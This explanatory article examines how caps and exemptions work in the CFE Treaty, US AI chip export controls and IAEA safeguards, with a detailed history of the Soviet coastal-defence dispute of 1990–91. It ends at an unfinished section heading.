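# Moving controlled capabilities to exempt recipients: how arms treaties, export controls and AI limits count them

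## Caps, counting rules and exemptions

A cap is a numerical limit on what a state, company or group may hold, receive or use. Arms-control treaties have long capped weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft, and governments have begun to cap the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Each cap depends on a counting rule, which determines which items count and against whose limit. Counting rules nearly always include exemptions, which leave out some items because of who has them or what they are for, such as a police force's armoured cars or a vehicle held for export.

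Suppose a holder has a cap of 100 units and owns exactly 100. If it moves 20 to a body whose holdings do not count towards the cap and then buys 20 more, it can truthfully report 100 units, although 120 now exist.

Whether a holder can move controlled capabilities to an exempt recipient depends on how the rules are drafted. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE Treaty, shows how many details those rules have to settle. Twenty-two states of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris, partly to remove the means for a surprise attack. It limited each group to 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and any single state to 13,300.

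Under Article III, every battle tank, armoured combat vehicle, artillery piece, combat aircraft and attack helicopter in the area counts unless it falls under one of seven exceptions. These cover items still in manufacture, used only for research and development, in historical collections, awaiting disposal, awaiting export, held by internal security forces (for some types only), or crossing the area within seven days. According to *Article III*, the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the treaty's text, a state that claims an exception bears the burden of proof. If the rule had counted only tanks held by the army and the air force, a government could have avoided it by creating a new service. The Soviet Union argued for a narrower reading that excluded its coastal-defence troops, among others, and the dispute delayed ratification for months.

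### What a cap can charge

A counting rule must assign each item to someone. It can do this by who owns the item, who holds it, where it is or what it does, and these criteria give different results for the 20 units in the example.

Under a rule based on ownership, the 20 units leave the count if the holder sells them or gives them away. They still count if the holder owns the exempt body and the rule treats a subsidiary's property as belonging to its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. US export controls on AI chips also consider the ultimate parent. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It lets chip factories rely on statements from designers headquartered in Taiwan and certain other places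 when judging whether a chip needs a licence. A designer does not qualify if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Possession is often easier to observe than ownership. The CFE exception for internal security forces depends on which organisation holds the vehicle. Under such a rule, the 20 units stop counting towards the cap on the day the exempt body parks them in its own depot, even if the original holder still owns them and can get them back on request.

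The CFE Treaty counts equipment mainly by location. Under a pure location rule, a holder that hands 20 of its 120 tanks to the ministry next door is still over its cap, because all 120 remain in the area. The rule's weak point is the area's boundary, since 20 tanks driven across it no longer count, even with the same owner and crews. Moving the boundary can also remove equipment from a count while the equipment stays put. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) describes a 1996 agreement that took one Ukrainian and several Russian districts out of the treaty's "flank" zone, a part of the area with its own limits. Equipment in those districts then stopped counting towards the flank limits. The negotiators set no regional limits for aircraft and helicopters because, as the Federation of American Scientists explains,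 these are so mobile that such limits would be extremely hard to apply and verify.

A cap can also limit how many items are in use. Each group was allowed 20,000 tanks, but no more than 16,500 of them could be in active units. The rest had to be kept in storage sites behind a continuous fence, with no firing range or training area inside. A customer can use a computer chip without possessing it by renting time on one in another country. The US government once treated such rentals as outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the earlier official advice, which said that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it therefore seemed that Chinese companies could rent the most advanced chips abroad even though they could not lawfully buy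 them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted that practice in November 2026.

Real rules mix these bases. A tank in Europe counted because of its location, but an infantry fighting vehicle at the same site could be exempt, depending on who held it.

### Exempt recipients and exempt purposes

An exempt recipient is a body whose holdings do not count against the cap, or which may receive items without a licence. An exempt purpose is a use that takes an item outside the cap or the licence requirement, whoever holds it. Under the CFE Treaty, internal security forces are an exempt recipient and research and development is an exempt purpose. Lawmakers often list both kinds together. A US tariff on certain AI chips is a tax rather than a cap, but its exemptions also mix the two. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists chips for use by startups, which are a class of recipient,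 alongside chips for repairs and for research and development, which are purposes.

Exemptions based on the recipient and exemptions based on purpose call for different checks. An inspector can establish once that a body is what it claims to be, and check again if the body changes. An item's purpose needs monitoring for as long as the item works, because what it is used for, or for whom, may change without any visible sign. For example, a tank in a research institute looks much like one in a regiment.

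Negotiators have ordinary reasons for granting exemptions, so an exemption is not in itself evidence of bad faith. States need armoured vehicles for policing, and a treaty meant to prevent surprise attack has little reason to count them all. Laboratories need specimens to test. Tanks built for foreign buyers would otherwise count against the producing country's cap, so the CFE negotiators exempted tanks awaiting export. If a state kept these tanks at declared military sites, it could use no more than ten such sites and had to keep the tanks distinguishable from its own. Regulators also exempt some trade to limit their workload. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its 2025 exemptions to spare a large number of low-risk deals from a broad new licence requirement.

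Secrecy is another reason for exemptions. A count that others can trust involves reports and often inspectors, and a government may prefer to leave a class of equipment out of a treaty rather than show it to foreigners. Other exemptions were probably concessions made to get a state to sign. One CFE protocol exempted up to 100 Soviet helicopters of two named models, provided they carried equipment for tasks such as reconnaissance. The parties dealt with land-based naval aircraft in a political declaration outside the treaty.

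Negotiators can limit the size of an exemption with a sublimit, which is a separate, smaller cap on what exempt recipients may hold. The internal security exception in the CFE Treaty never covered tanks or artillery, and it covered at most 1,000 armoured infantry fighting vehicles per state. Any vehicles above that number counted as usual. If the exempt body in the example had a sublimit of 10, the other 10 of its 20 units would count toward the holder's total again. The holder would have to report 110 units and would be in breach.

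The CFE Treaty also has a normal-practice test, under which a holder may use an exemption only in line with its past practice. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research in the years before it signed. If it then declared 500 research tanks, the other parties could treat the claim as inconsistent with its normal practices, and so prohibited. Enforcement is slow, because a state has to explain an unusually high number only if it has reported one in more than two successive annual information exchanges and another party asks. A holder could therefore keep 450 extra tanks uncounted for two years before it had to explain them. The test also can't be applied to a newly founded body, which has no past practice to compare with.

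### Reassignment and the moves that resemble it

Reassignment means moving an item, or its use, to an exempt recipient or purpose while the capability continues to exist. The holder in the example has reassigned 20 units, and may have done so openly and with all the required paperwork. It is unclear whether the rule should count those units and, if so, toward whose total.

Diversion is sending an item to a recipient or use that the rules forbid. If the holder had sold its 20 units to a buyer under embargo, the sale would clearly be a breach, and the difficulty would be detecting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports persistent efforts to divert AI chips through intermediaries and shell companies. It also warns that a designer may understate a chip's performance so that the manufacturer believes no licence is needed. In practice, diversion can be hard to distinguish from reassignment.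 If an exempt body passes its units on to a forbidden user, the reassignment becomes a diversion, even though the first transfer was lawful.

Moving items out of the area a treaty covers lowers the count, as reassignment does, but it also takes them away from the place the treaty was meant to protect. Twenty tanks sent east of the Urals remain under the same government's control, but it would need trains and time to bring them back before they could threaten anyone in Central Europe. Distance reduces the threat from tanks much more than the threat from anything its owner can operate over a network.

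Real disposal ends the capability, at least for the purpose the cap addresses. The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* lists the accepted procedures, and an item left the count only once the state had carried out one of them and notified the other parties. Foreign inspectors could watch, and the state could not refuse them. Destroying equipment counted as a reduction only if the state had declared it in the treaty area at signature, so a state could not meet its obligations with old stock brought in from elsewhere.

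Items awaiting disposal had left service and were exempt, yet they still existed. The treaty allowed each state eight sites for them, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* notes that each state had to notify the others once a year of how many items it had decommissioned and of which types.

### Four questions about any move

Four questions distinguish these cases: whether the capability survives, who can direct it, whether the original holder can recall it, and whether the total grew. The same questions apply to tanks, chips and AI models. The table gives the answers for the 100-unit holder, assuming in each case that it buys 20 new units after parting with 20 old ones.

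| What happens to the first 20 units | Does the capability survive? | Who can direct it? | Can the holder recall it? | Did the total grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassignment to an exempt body | Yes | The exempt body, or the holder through it | Often, if both answer to the same government or owner | Yes, to 120 |
| Diversion to a forbidden buyer | Yes | The buyer | Seldom | Yes, to 120 |
| Removal from the treaty area | Yes | The holder | Yes, after transport | Yes, to 120, of which 100 are in the area |
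| Destruction by an agreed procedure | No | Nobody | No | No, it stays at 100 |

The number of units in existence rises only because of the purchase. If the holder had moved 20 units and bought nothing, it would report 80, and 100 would still exist. The exemption would have created unused room under the cap. A state might leave that room empty for years, so an observer learns less from a single report than from a series of totals that includes the exempt holdings.

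Judging direction and recall also requires looking beyond formal records. An interior ministry may own its vehicles outright and still put them under army command in a war. By contrast, a tank in a museum survives in a sense, but it may take months of work to make it usable in combat. Both direction and recall are matters of degree, and reasonable observers can weigh them differently.

### Licences, AI chips and the units of computing

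Limits on AI mostly developed from export control, whose basic instrument is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given destination or recipient. US rules require a licence for many advanced chips, and they also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within one. If a warning sign appears, the exporter must investigate the end user, the person or body that finally uses the item. A licence requirement alone does not cap exports, because an agency can grant as many licences as it likes.

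A licence can still carry a numerical cap. The bureau set one in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips an exporter sends to China and Macau under a licence may have at most half the total computing speed of the identical chips that go to US customers. The cap is a ratio, so it rises when US sales rise.

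An AI chip is a processor that performs a great many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running a model. The US measure of its speed is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 150 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

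Under the bureau's 2025 rule, a chip enters the strictest category on speed alone at 4,800. A slower chip falls outside the controls on processing chips if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. In effect, the definition of the controlled item includes an exemption based on purpose.

Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of many chips. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. The CFE Treaty counted each tank as one, whether old or new, but a cap on aggregate TPP counts performance, so a holder that replaces ten chips with one chip ten times as fast reports the same figure.

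Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. TPP measures a chip's speed, so the amount of training compute a chip can supply depends on how long it runs. A chip with a TPP of 16,000 at 16 bits can perform at most 1,000 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that peak, 750 of these chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. They can perform as many again for another user in the next 100 days, and a count of chips would not change.

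A cap on training compute therefore has its own loophole. Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute for any one model, and the counting rule counts only the developer's own training runs. The developer uses 100 units, hands the partly trained model to an exempt partner that uses 20 more to train it further, and then takes the model back. The developer reports only 100 units for a model that took 120 to train.

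## Transfers to another branch of the same government: the Soviet coastal-defence dispute

A dispute over the CFE Treaty's counting rule began before the treaty entered into force. On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, the 22 states met in Vienna to exchange books of data on their forces. In its books, the Soviet Union placed three army divisions under the navy and left their tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery out of the count. The divisions remained under the same government and inside the treaty area. The other 21 signatories rejected the change, and reaching a settlement took almost seven months.

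### The limits on each exemption

Article III exempts seven classes of equipment, but only two have a sublimit. The table follows the treaty text hosted by NTI (1990), an American security non-profit.

| Exempt items | Main condition | Sublimit |
|---|---|---|
| In manufacture or factory testing | None | None |
| In research and development | No other use | None |
| In historical collections | None | None |
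| Out of service and awaiting disposal | At most eight declared sites | 1 per cent of the state's holdings or 250 items, whichever is greater |
| Awaiting export | Only temporarily in the area; at most ten declared sites | None |
| With internal security organisations | Only personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles, heavy armament combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters | 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles, at most 600 of them in the flank zone |
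| In transit through the area | At most seven days | None |

Article XII describes the sublimit on infantry fighting vehicles as a safeguard against circumvention. It also requires a government to keep its internal security forces from acquiring more combat capability than their work needs, although the treaty does not specify how to measure that need. Armoured personnel carriers, which carry troops but usually mount only light weapons, have no sublimit.

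Under the same article, a state that moves tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft or attack helicopters from its conventional armed forces to another of its organisations must notify all the other parties no later than the day the move takes effect. The notice gives the number of each type and the date of the physical transfer. Personnel carriers are missing from this list too, so a state could transfer a thousand of them to its interior ministry without a special notice. The other parties would probably find out from the next annual data exchange.

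For most exemptions, the only restraint on numbers is the normal-practice test. The treaty's text gives no date for measuring what is normal. The Federation of American Scientists commentary assumes the baseline is practice before 19 November 1990, but a state that had kept 500 research tanks for several years could argue that 500 had become its normal number. A state that has to explain its numbers does so in the Joint Consultative Group, where all the parties settle disputes by consensus, so that state can block a finding against itself.

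According to the US Senate's report on the treaty, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria sharply raised their export plans in the three months after signing. Czechoslovakia planned to export some 5,560 items, including about 300 tanks for Syria, and Bulgaria planned to export 1,326. The United States and other parties questioned whether these numbers matched past practice.

The answer made a large difference to how much equipment had to be destroyed. Czechoslovakia had declared 3,035 tanks in November 1990, according to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists site. Its limit was 1,435, so it would have had to eliminate 1,600. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a revised figure of 1,797 tanks, of which Czechoslovakia had to eliminate 362. The export exemption probably explains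 most of the difference.

### Three divisions join the navy

The Soviet Union left out equipment held by organisations other than its army and air force: the coastal defence forces, the naval infantry, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operated the land-based nuclear missiles), civil defence, the internal security forces and DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, a State Department commentary on the eventual settlement, puts the omission at more than 6,000 items.

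The signatories had 90 days to correct their data. In February 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count DOSAAF's equipment and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces, which left 5,457 items still in dispute.

| Organisation | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery pieces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
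| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

These items equalled about 8 per cent of the ground equipment that the Soviet Union declared, but exempting them would have had a much larger effect on artillery reductions. By Koulik and Kokoski's figures, declared Soviet artillery exceeded the country's limit by 763 pieces. Counting the 1,080 coastal and naval pieces raised the excess to 1,843, so the exemption would have spared more than half the artillery that the Soviet Union otherwise had to destroy.

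US officials explained the motive in different ways. Pentagon officials put it down to "plain old chiseling" by the Soviet military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger*. A State Department expert suggested that the General Staff wanted navies included in the next round of arms control. The expert added that Soviet commanders, having lost the Warsaw Pact as a buffer, were trying to keep as many weapons in Europe as they could. General Omelichev, first deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that the coastal reorganisation had started in 1987 as a defence against NATO's superior amphibious forces. If so, it began before the treaty negotiations opened in March 1989, but a genuine military reason for moving a division doesn't settle whether its tanks count under the treaty.

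### The case for and against counting naval tanks

The Soviet side based its argument on the mandate for the Vienna negotiations, which covered ground, air and air-defence forces but excluded navies at the insistence of the United States. It pointed out that coastal defence and naval infantry units belonged to the navy. Omelichev concluded that these units, like all naval forces, had never been a subject of the negotiations, so the treaty could not apply to them. Defence Minister Yazov told American negotiators that the units' equipment might belong in some future treaty on naval forces.

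The Soviet Union needed a separate argument for the rocket forces because they were not naval. Soviet diplomats said that the forces' personnel carriers served internal security, which would bring the vehicles under an exception that Article III does contain. They offered no explanation for the 18 civil defence vehicles.

The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, argued that the three divisions' equipment still counted, though they did not dispute that the divisions now belonged to the navy. Article III applies to "all" tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the area, and it does not mention branches of the armed forces. Where the negotiators wanted to exempt an organisation, they named it and listed the types of equipment it could hold uncounted, as they did for internal security forces. They did not name naval infantry or coastal defence forces. On this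 reading, the mandate's exclusion of navies keeps ships out of the treaty but not tanks on land.

The 21 also found no support for the Soviet position in the negotiating record. According to the Federation of American Scientists analysis, the parties had agreed during the talks that naval infantry units would be exempt from routine inspection and would face only challenge inspections, in which inspectors ask to see a site that the state has not declared. This counts heavily against the Soviet position, because the parties would have had little reason to agree how to inspect naval infantry if the treaty did not cover it.

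The separate declaration on land-based naval aircraft is more ambiguous evidence. The parties would hardly have needed it if naval ownership had been enough to put equipment outside the treaty. The Soviet Union could have argued that the declaration showed that naval forces were to be covered by separate agreements. But no such agreement existed for naval tanks, and under the treaty's structure a state that claims an exemption has to prove it. The 21 had much the better case on the text.

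They also had a practical reason to hold out. In a memorandum that the Senate printed after the *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*, the Congressional Budget Office observed that the Soviet reading would set a precedent for exempting land-based naval units in general. The treaty does not limit how many divisions a state may assign to its navy, so under that reading any party could have kept an army of any size by redesignating part of it as naval.

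### From deadlock to the statements of June 1991

R. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, flew to Moscow in December 1990 but made no progress with Yazov. When the February corrections still left out the disputed units, Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Moscow then offered not to repeat the manoeuvre if the three divisions could keep their naval status. In March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. 'Half a Loaf' on European Arms Treaty*, it offered to count half of the roughly 5,000 disputed items.

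The United States rejected both offers because accepting either would have conceded that a government could exempt tanks by reassigning them. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Baker told the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, that 22 countries had signed the treaty "and only one has changed the rules". In late May, General Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, brought a proposal to Washington that resolved the dispute. The coastal and naval units would keep their equipment, but all of it would count towards the Soviet total.

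The 22 states adopted the settlement at an extraordinary conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The State Department analysis and a British ministerial answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1991 vol 194 c419W* (1991) both give that place and date. The Dutch treaty record at Overheid.nl (1992) also dates the Soviet commitment to 14 June. The Federation of American Scientists history puts the conference in The Hague on 18 June, which is probably a mistake.

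The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) capped Soviet holdings in coastal defence, naval infantry and the rocket forces at their declared levels. These caps alone would have left the Soviet Union with 3,738 coastal and naval items on top of its national limit. The statement therefore also committed it, from 40 months after the treaty's entry into force, to keep its holdings in the rest of the treaty area below that limit by the number of items in the coastal and naval units.

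The national limit for tanks was 13,150. With 933 tanks in the coastal and naval units, all other Soviet forces in the area could have 12,217. If the navy gave up 433 of its tanks, the other forces could have 12,650. The total could not exceed 13,150, so the Soviet Union could no longer keep more tanks by moving them between services. The offset also applied to the regional limits. In the flank zone, for instance, the Soviet Union could have 1,850 tanks in active units, and any coastal tanks stationed there reduced the number left for other forces.

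To reach these totals, the Soviet Union had to eliminate 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces in addition to its existing obligations. The equipment could come from other units instead of the three divisions. The statement required the Soviet Union to destroy or convert, inside the treaty area, half of the 933 tanks, half of the 1,080 artillery pieces and half of 972 of the armoured vehicles. American lawyers noticed that half of 933 is 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up.

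The rules for the other half were looser. The Soviet Union could withdraw 466 tanks, 486 vehicles and 540 artillery pieces beyond the Urals and destroy an equal number of items there instead. It could therefore keep its newer equipment and scrap old stock. Other states had no right to inspect this destruction on site, but the Soviet Union had to leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm it.

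Neither side had to admit that it had been wrong about Article III. The Soviet Union described its obligations as lying "outside the framework of the Treaty". The drafters also replaced the treaty's own term for equipment, "limited by the Treaty", with "in the Treaty-limited categories", which left open whether the treaty itself limited naval tanks. Moscow promised "separate" information about the coastal and naval units, as if they were not part of its conventional forces, but in as much detail as it gave for the forces it did count. The other 21 states replied in identical words that the statement was a satisfactory basis for moving towards ratification. The British minister was similarly careful, telling Parliament that the Soviet Union would "in practice" comply with the limits.

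In return, the 21 obtained a rule for the future in Section VI of the statement. All land-based equipment in the limited categories counts "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty, the statement itself or the declaration on naval aircraft exempts it. This rule brought the civil defence vehicles back into the count. The Soviet Union never renounced its reading of Article III but bound itself not to rely on that reading again.

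Because the obligations are in a separate statement, a breach of them is not automatically a breach of the treaty, even though the statement is just as binding. Other parties could respond to a serious violation by withdrawing, which would have ended the limits on their own forces too.

### What stayed outside the count

The largest group left out of the count was the rocket forces' 1,701 personnel carriers. The settlement accepted them as internal security equipment and gave them a sublimit but no offset, so the Soviet Union could have these 1,701 in addition to 20,000 counted armoured vehicles. It also barred the rocket forces from having any other kind of treaty-limited equipment, a stricter condition than Article III imposes on internal security forces in general. American officials had their own reason to be lenient, because they worried about the security of Soviet nuclear materials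 if the country became unstable, and troops in armoured carriers could help guard them.

Conversion removed another 753 vehicles from the count. The MT-LB is a light tracked vehicle that can tow artillery or carry an infantry squad. The settlement allowed the Soviet Union to remove the seats along one side and weld in ammunition racks, which made the vehicle an MT-LB-AT, a "look-alike" that the treaty does not count. It kept its engine, tracks and armour but could no longer carry a full squad. These vehicles made up a fifth of the 3,738 items that the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate under the settlement.

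The treaty had allowed this modification from the start, so the loophole predated the settlement. According to a Soviet figure repeated in the Senate report, the Soviet Union had already modified 8,900 MT-LBs by late 1991. The modified vehicle could still tow artillery as well as before, but it had lost much of its value as a troop carrier, though a workshop could presumably cut the racks out again. The other parties could keep track of the modified vehicles because the annual data exchange still covered look-alikes.

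Inspectors also had less access to the coastal and naval units than to army divisions. The number of routine inspections a state must accept depends on how many units and sites with limited equipment it declares. Coastal and naval units were not on that list, so they added nothing to the Soviet quota. Inspectors could visit them only through challenge inspections, which a state may refuse if it gives a reasonable assurance that the site contains no limited equipment. That assurance means little from a government that denies its naval tanks are "limited". To address this concern, the Soviet negotiators accepted that systematic refusal would violate their duty to ensure effective verification, though they reserved the right to refuse in exceptional cases.

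### The larger move beyond the Urals

While diplomats argued over 5,457 items, more than ten times as many had already left the treaty area. Soviet holdings between the Atlantic and the Urals fell steeply between July 1988 and November 1990, on the figures in the Federation of American Scientists history:

| Category | 1 July 1988 | 18 November 1990 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 20,886 |
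| Artillery pieces | 42,400 | 13,828 | 28,572 |
| Armoured vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 28,452 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 77,910 |

This is a fall of 55 per cent. The history's own figures, 27,452 for armoured vehicles and 76,910 for the total, reflect a subtraction error of 1,000.

Most of this equipment still existed. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Government said it had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals between January 1989 and the signing. The Soviet Union had destroyed, exported or modified most of the rest. Of the 57,300 items moved, 20,800 went to military units in the east, 29,500 went into storage, and 7,000, all artillery, were used for replacement and repair.

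The move was lawful because the treaty, still under negotiation, would require states to reduce only equipment that was in the area at signature. A tank that crossed the Urals by 19 November 1990, the date of signature, therefore escaped destruction. Koulik and Kokoski estimate that the Warsaw Pact would destroy only about half of the 100,000 weapons that observers had originally expected. The British government, in Hansard's *HC Deb 15 March 1991 vol 187 c711W* (1991), called the transfer "not illegal" but objected to a potentially threatening stockpile just outside the treaty area. In Senate testimony available on the Federation of American Scientists site, NATO's commander, General Galvin, said he had asked Moiseyev for the reason and was told that the army was shrinking and had in effect parked the equipment until it knew what it needed.

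NATO states also saved equipment from destruction. The United States sent about 14 per cent of its tanks in Europe to Egypt and several other countries, according to Koulik and Kokoski. NATO also planned to transfer more than 2,500 tanks from Central Europe to allies on its outer edges. Some of these allies had room under their limits, and others had older tanks to scrap. Tanks sent to allies inside the treaty area still counted, but against the recipient's limit.

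The 21 states held up the treaty over the smaller transfer partly because of distance. The Congressional Budget Office noted that forces east of the Urals would have to travel more than 1,500 miles to reach NATO's eastern border, whereas the coastal divisions were already in Europe. The naval exemption would also have remained available for as long as the treaty lasted. Sending tanks east after signing, by contrast, no longer reduced the number that the Soviet Union had to destroy, because the treaty based that number on its holdings at signature.

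American agencies struggled to verify the Soviet figures. Their first estimates suggested that Moscow had failed to declare 20,000 to 40,000 items, and by early 1991 they had lowered the estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. In July, however, Galvin said the United States could not trace about 18,000 items. A statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report treated all 18,000 as undeclared equipment inside the area and accused the Soviet Union of fraud. It cited testimony by the acting director of central intelligence that some weapons did not reach the east until about a month after the signing.

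Galvin gave a more modest explanation, that satellites cannot see into warehouses and the equipment was scattered across a vast country. Failing to find a tank is weak evidence that it was west of the Urals on a particular day. In testimony quoted in the same statement, Woolsey described some 800 aircraft and a similar number of ground items with reasonable confidence, and further items in the "very low thousands". Some items were therefore probably falsely declared, but far fewer than 18,000.

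To calm the other parties, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the items it had moved beyond the Urals, about a quarter of the total, by the end of 1995. It also promised not to store the rest in complete sets for military units, which would have made a quick return easier. The promises were political and had no legal force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports that Russia, which inherited the pledge, made slow progress and announced six weeks before the deadline that it could not afford to finish. General Kharchenko argued that the weather had already made the equipment useless. In May 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to leave hatches and engine covers open on weather-damaged vehicles and to let foreign experts examine them.

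### Coastal units in Crimea and the end of the treaty

The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 raised a new question about which state the coastal units' tanks should count against. The 126th Coastal Defence Division and the 810th Marine Brigade were in Crimea, on Ukrainian territory, but belonged to the Black Sea Fleet under Russian control. In 1995 they had 271 tanks, 749 armoured vehicles and 208 artillery systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine, Complying with CFE, Seeks Withdrawal of Russian Ground Forces*. All 1,228 items officially counted against Ukraine's cap, although Russia had the use of them. Ukraine asked Russia, without success, to eliminate or withdraw them before the November deadline for reductions.

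The parties had counted equipment in the Baltic states against the state that controlled it, whereas in Crimea they counted it against the state whose territory it was on. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became independent, large Soviet forces were still there. Soviet data listed 777 tanks in the three states at signature. The Soviet Union made a binding statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, that all such equipment would count as its own holdings and towards its own reductions.

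The Jamestown Foundation's later account, *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, claims that an American officer advised Moiseyev in 1991 to transfer the disputed divisions to the Interior Ministry, whose holdings the treaty partly exempts, and that Moscow adopted the idea. It is doubtful that Moscow transferred the disputed divisions themselves, because the June statement left their equipment in naval units and the Crimean division was still part of the Black Sea Fleet four years later. Moscow may have moved other equipment to the Interior Ministry, since the exception for internal security forces was still available and had no sublimit for personnel carriers.

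The treaty no longer limits any of these forces. Russia announced in July 2007 that it would suspend its participation, did so that December, and formally withdrew in November 2023. The NATO members that were parties suspended the treaty in response to the withdrawal. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, asks whether the treaty could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

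## Exemptions by purpose: nuclear submarine fuel and controlled chemicals

The Soviet Union kept tanks out of its count by transferring them to another service. An exemption based on purpose can apply without a transfer. A government can leave a batch of uranium in the same store and declare it power-station fuel one year and submarine fuel the next. AI rules also have exemptions based on purpose. For example, the US rule of November 2026 exempts recommender systems, and some AI laws exclude military and research use.

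The international rules on nuclear material and toxic chemicals depend on what the materials are used for, because both have many lawful uses. Nuclear safeguards set no limit on how much uranium a state may put into submarines. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each state at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total, for all permitted purposes.

### How paragraph 14 works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids nuclear weapons to all but five of its parties. The others accept safeguards, which are checks on their uranium and plutonium by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors keep an account of the material and verify it with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, applies these checks to all material in "peaceful nuclear activities" and is meant to detect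 any diversion to nuclear explosives. A submarine reactor fits neither category because its use is military but not explosive.

The drafters left this gap knowingly. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2023), the committee that negotiated the standard agreement worked from a note by the IAEA's Director General. The note already provided for leaving non-explosive military uses outside safeguards, because the NPT did not prohibit them. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, regards the result as a loophole. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025) recounts that Italy and Germany intervened on the scope of safeguards during the NPT talks of 1967–68 and later helped to get paragraph 14 into the standard agreement.

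A state that wants to use paragraph 14 must tell the IAEA what the activity is and give two assurances. The first is that the military use will not break any earlier promise, covered by safeguards, to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The second is that the state will not use the material for nuclear weapons or other explosive devices while safeguards do not apply.

The state and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. During that time the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country, and of any exports. The agency can negotiate over timing, procedures and reporting, so it could withhold agreement until the state offered better reporting, although the text obliges it to agree as promptly as possible. It has no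 power to approve or reject the military activity, so it could not refuse because it objected to the submarines. Its agreement also gives it no classified knowledge of that activity.

Paragraph 14 suspends safeguards only while the material is in the exempt activity, and they resume as soon as it returns to a peaceful one. But the paragraph does not define when the exempt activity begins or ends. It might begin when the fuel enters the reactor, or as early as the enrichment plant, in which case much of a state's fuel production could go uninspected. A navy could also keep a used reactor core in its own depot for decades and argue that storage is part of running submarines.

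The same agreement is much stricter about small exemptions. At a state's request the IAEA must exempt plutonium and enriched uranium from safeguards, but only up to one kilogram in total. Plutonium counts at its full weight. The charge for uranium depends on its enrichment *e*, the share of the isotope uranium-235:

charge = weight × *e*, if *e* is 0.2 or more

charge = weight × 5*e*², if *e* is below 0.2

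The allowance therefore covers about 1.08 kilograms of uranium at 93 per cent enrichment, 5 kilograms at 20 per cent, or 80 kilograms at 5 per cent. Paragraph 14 has no such limit, although a submarine fleet needs far more uranium than a laboratory.

### Australia and Brazil in 2026

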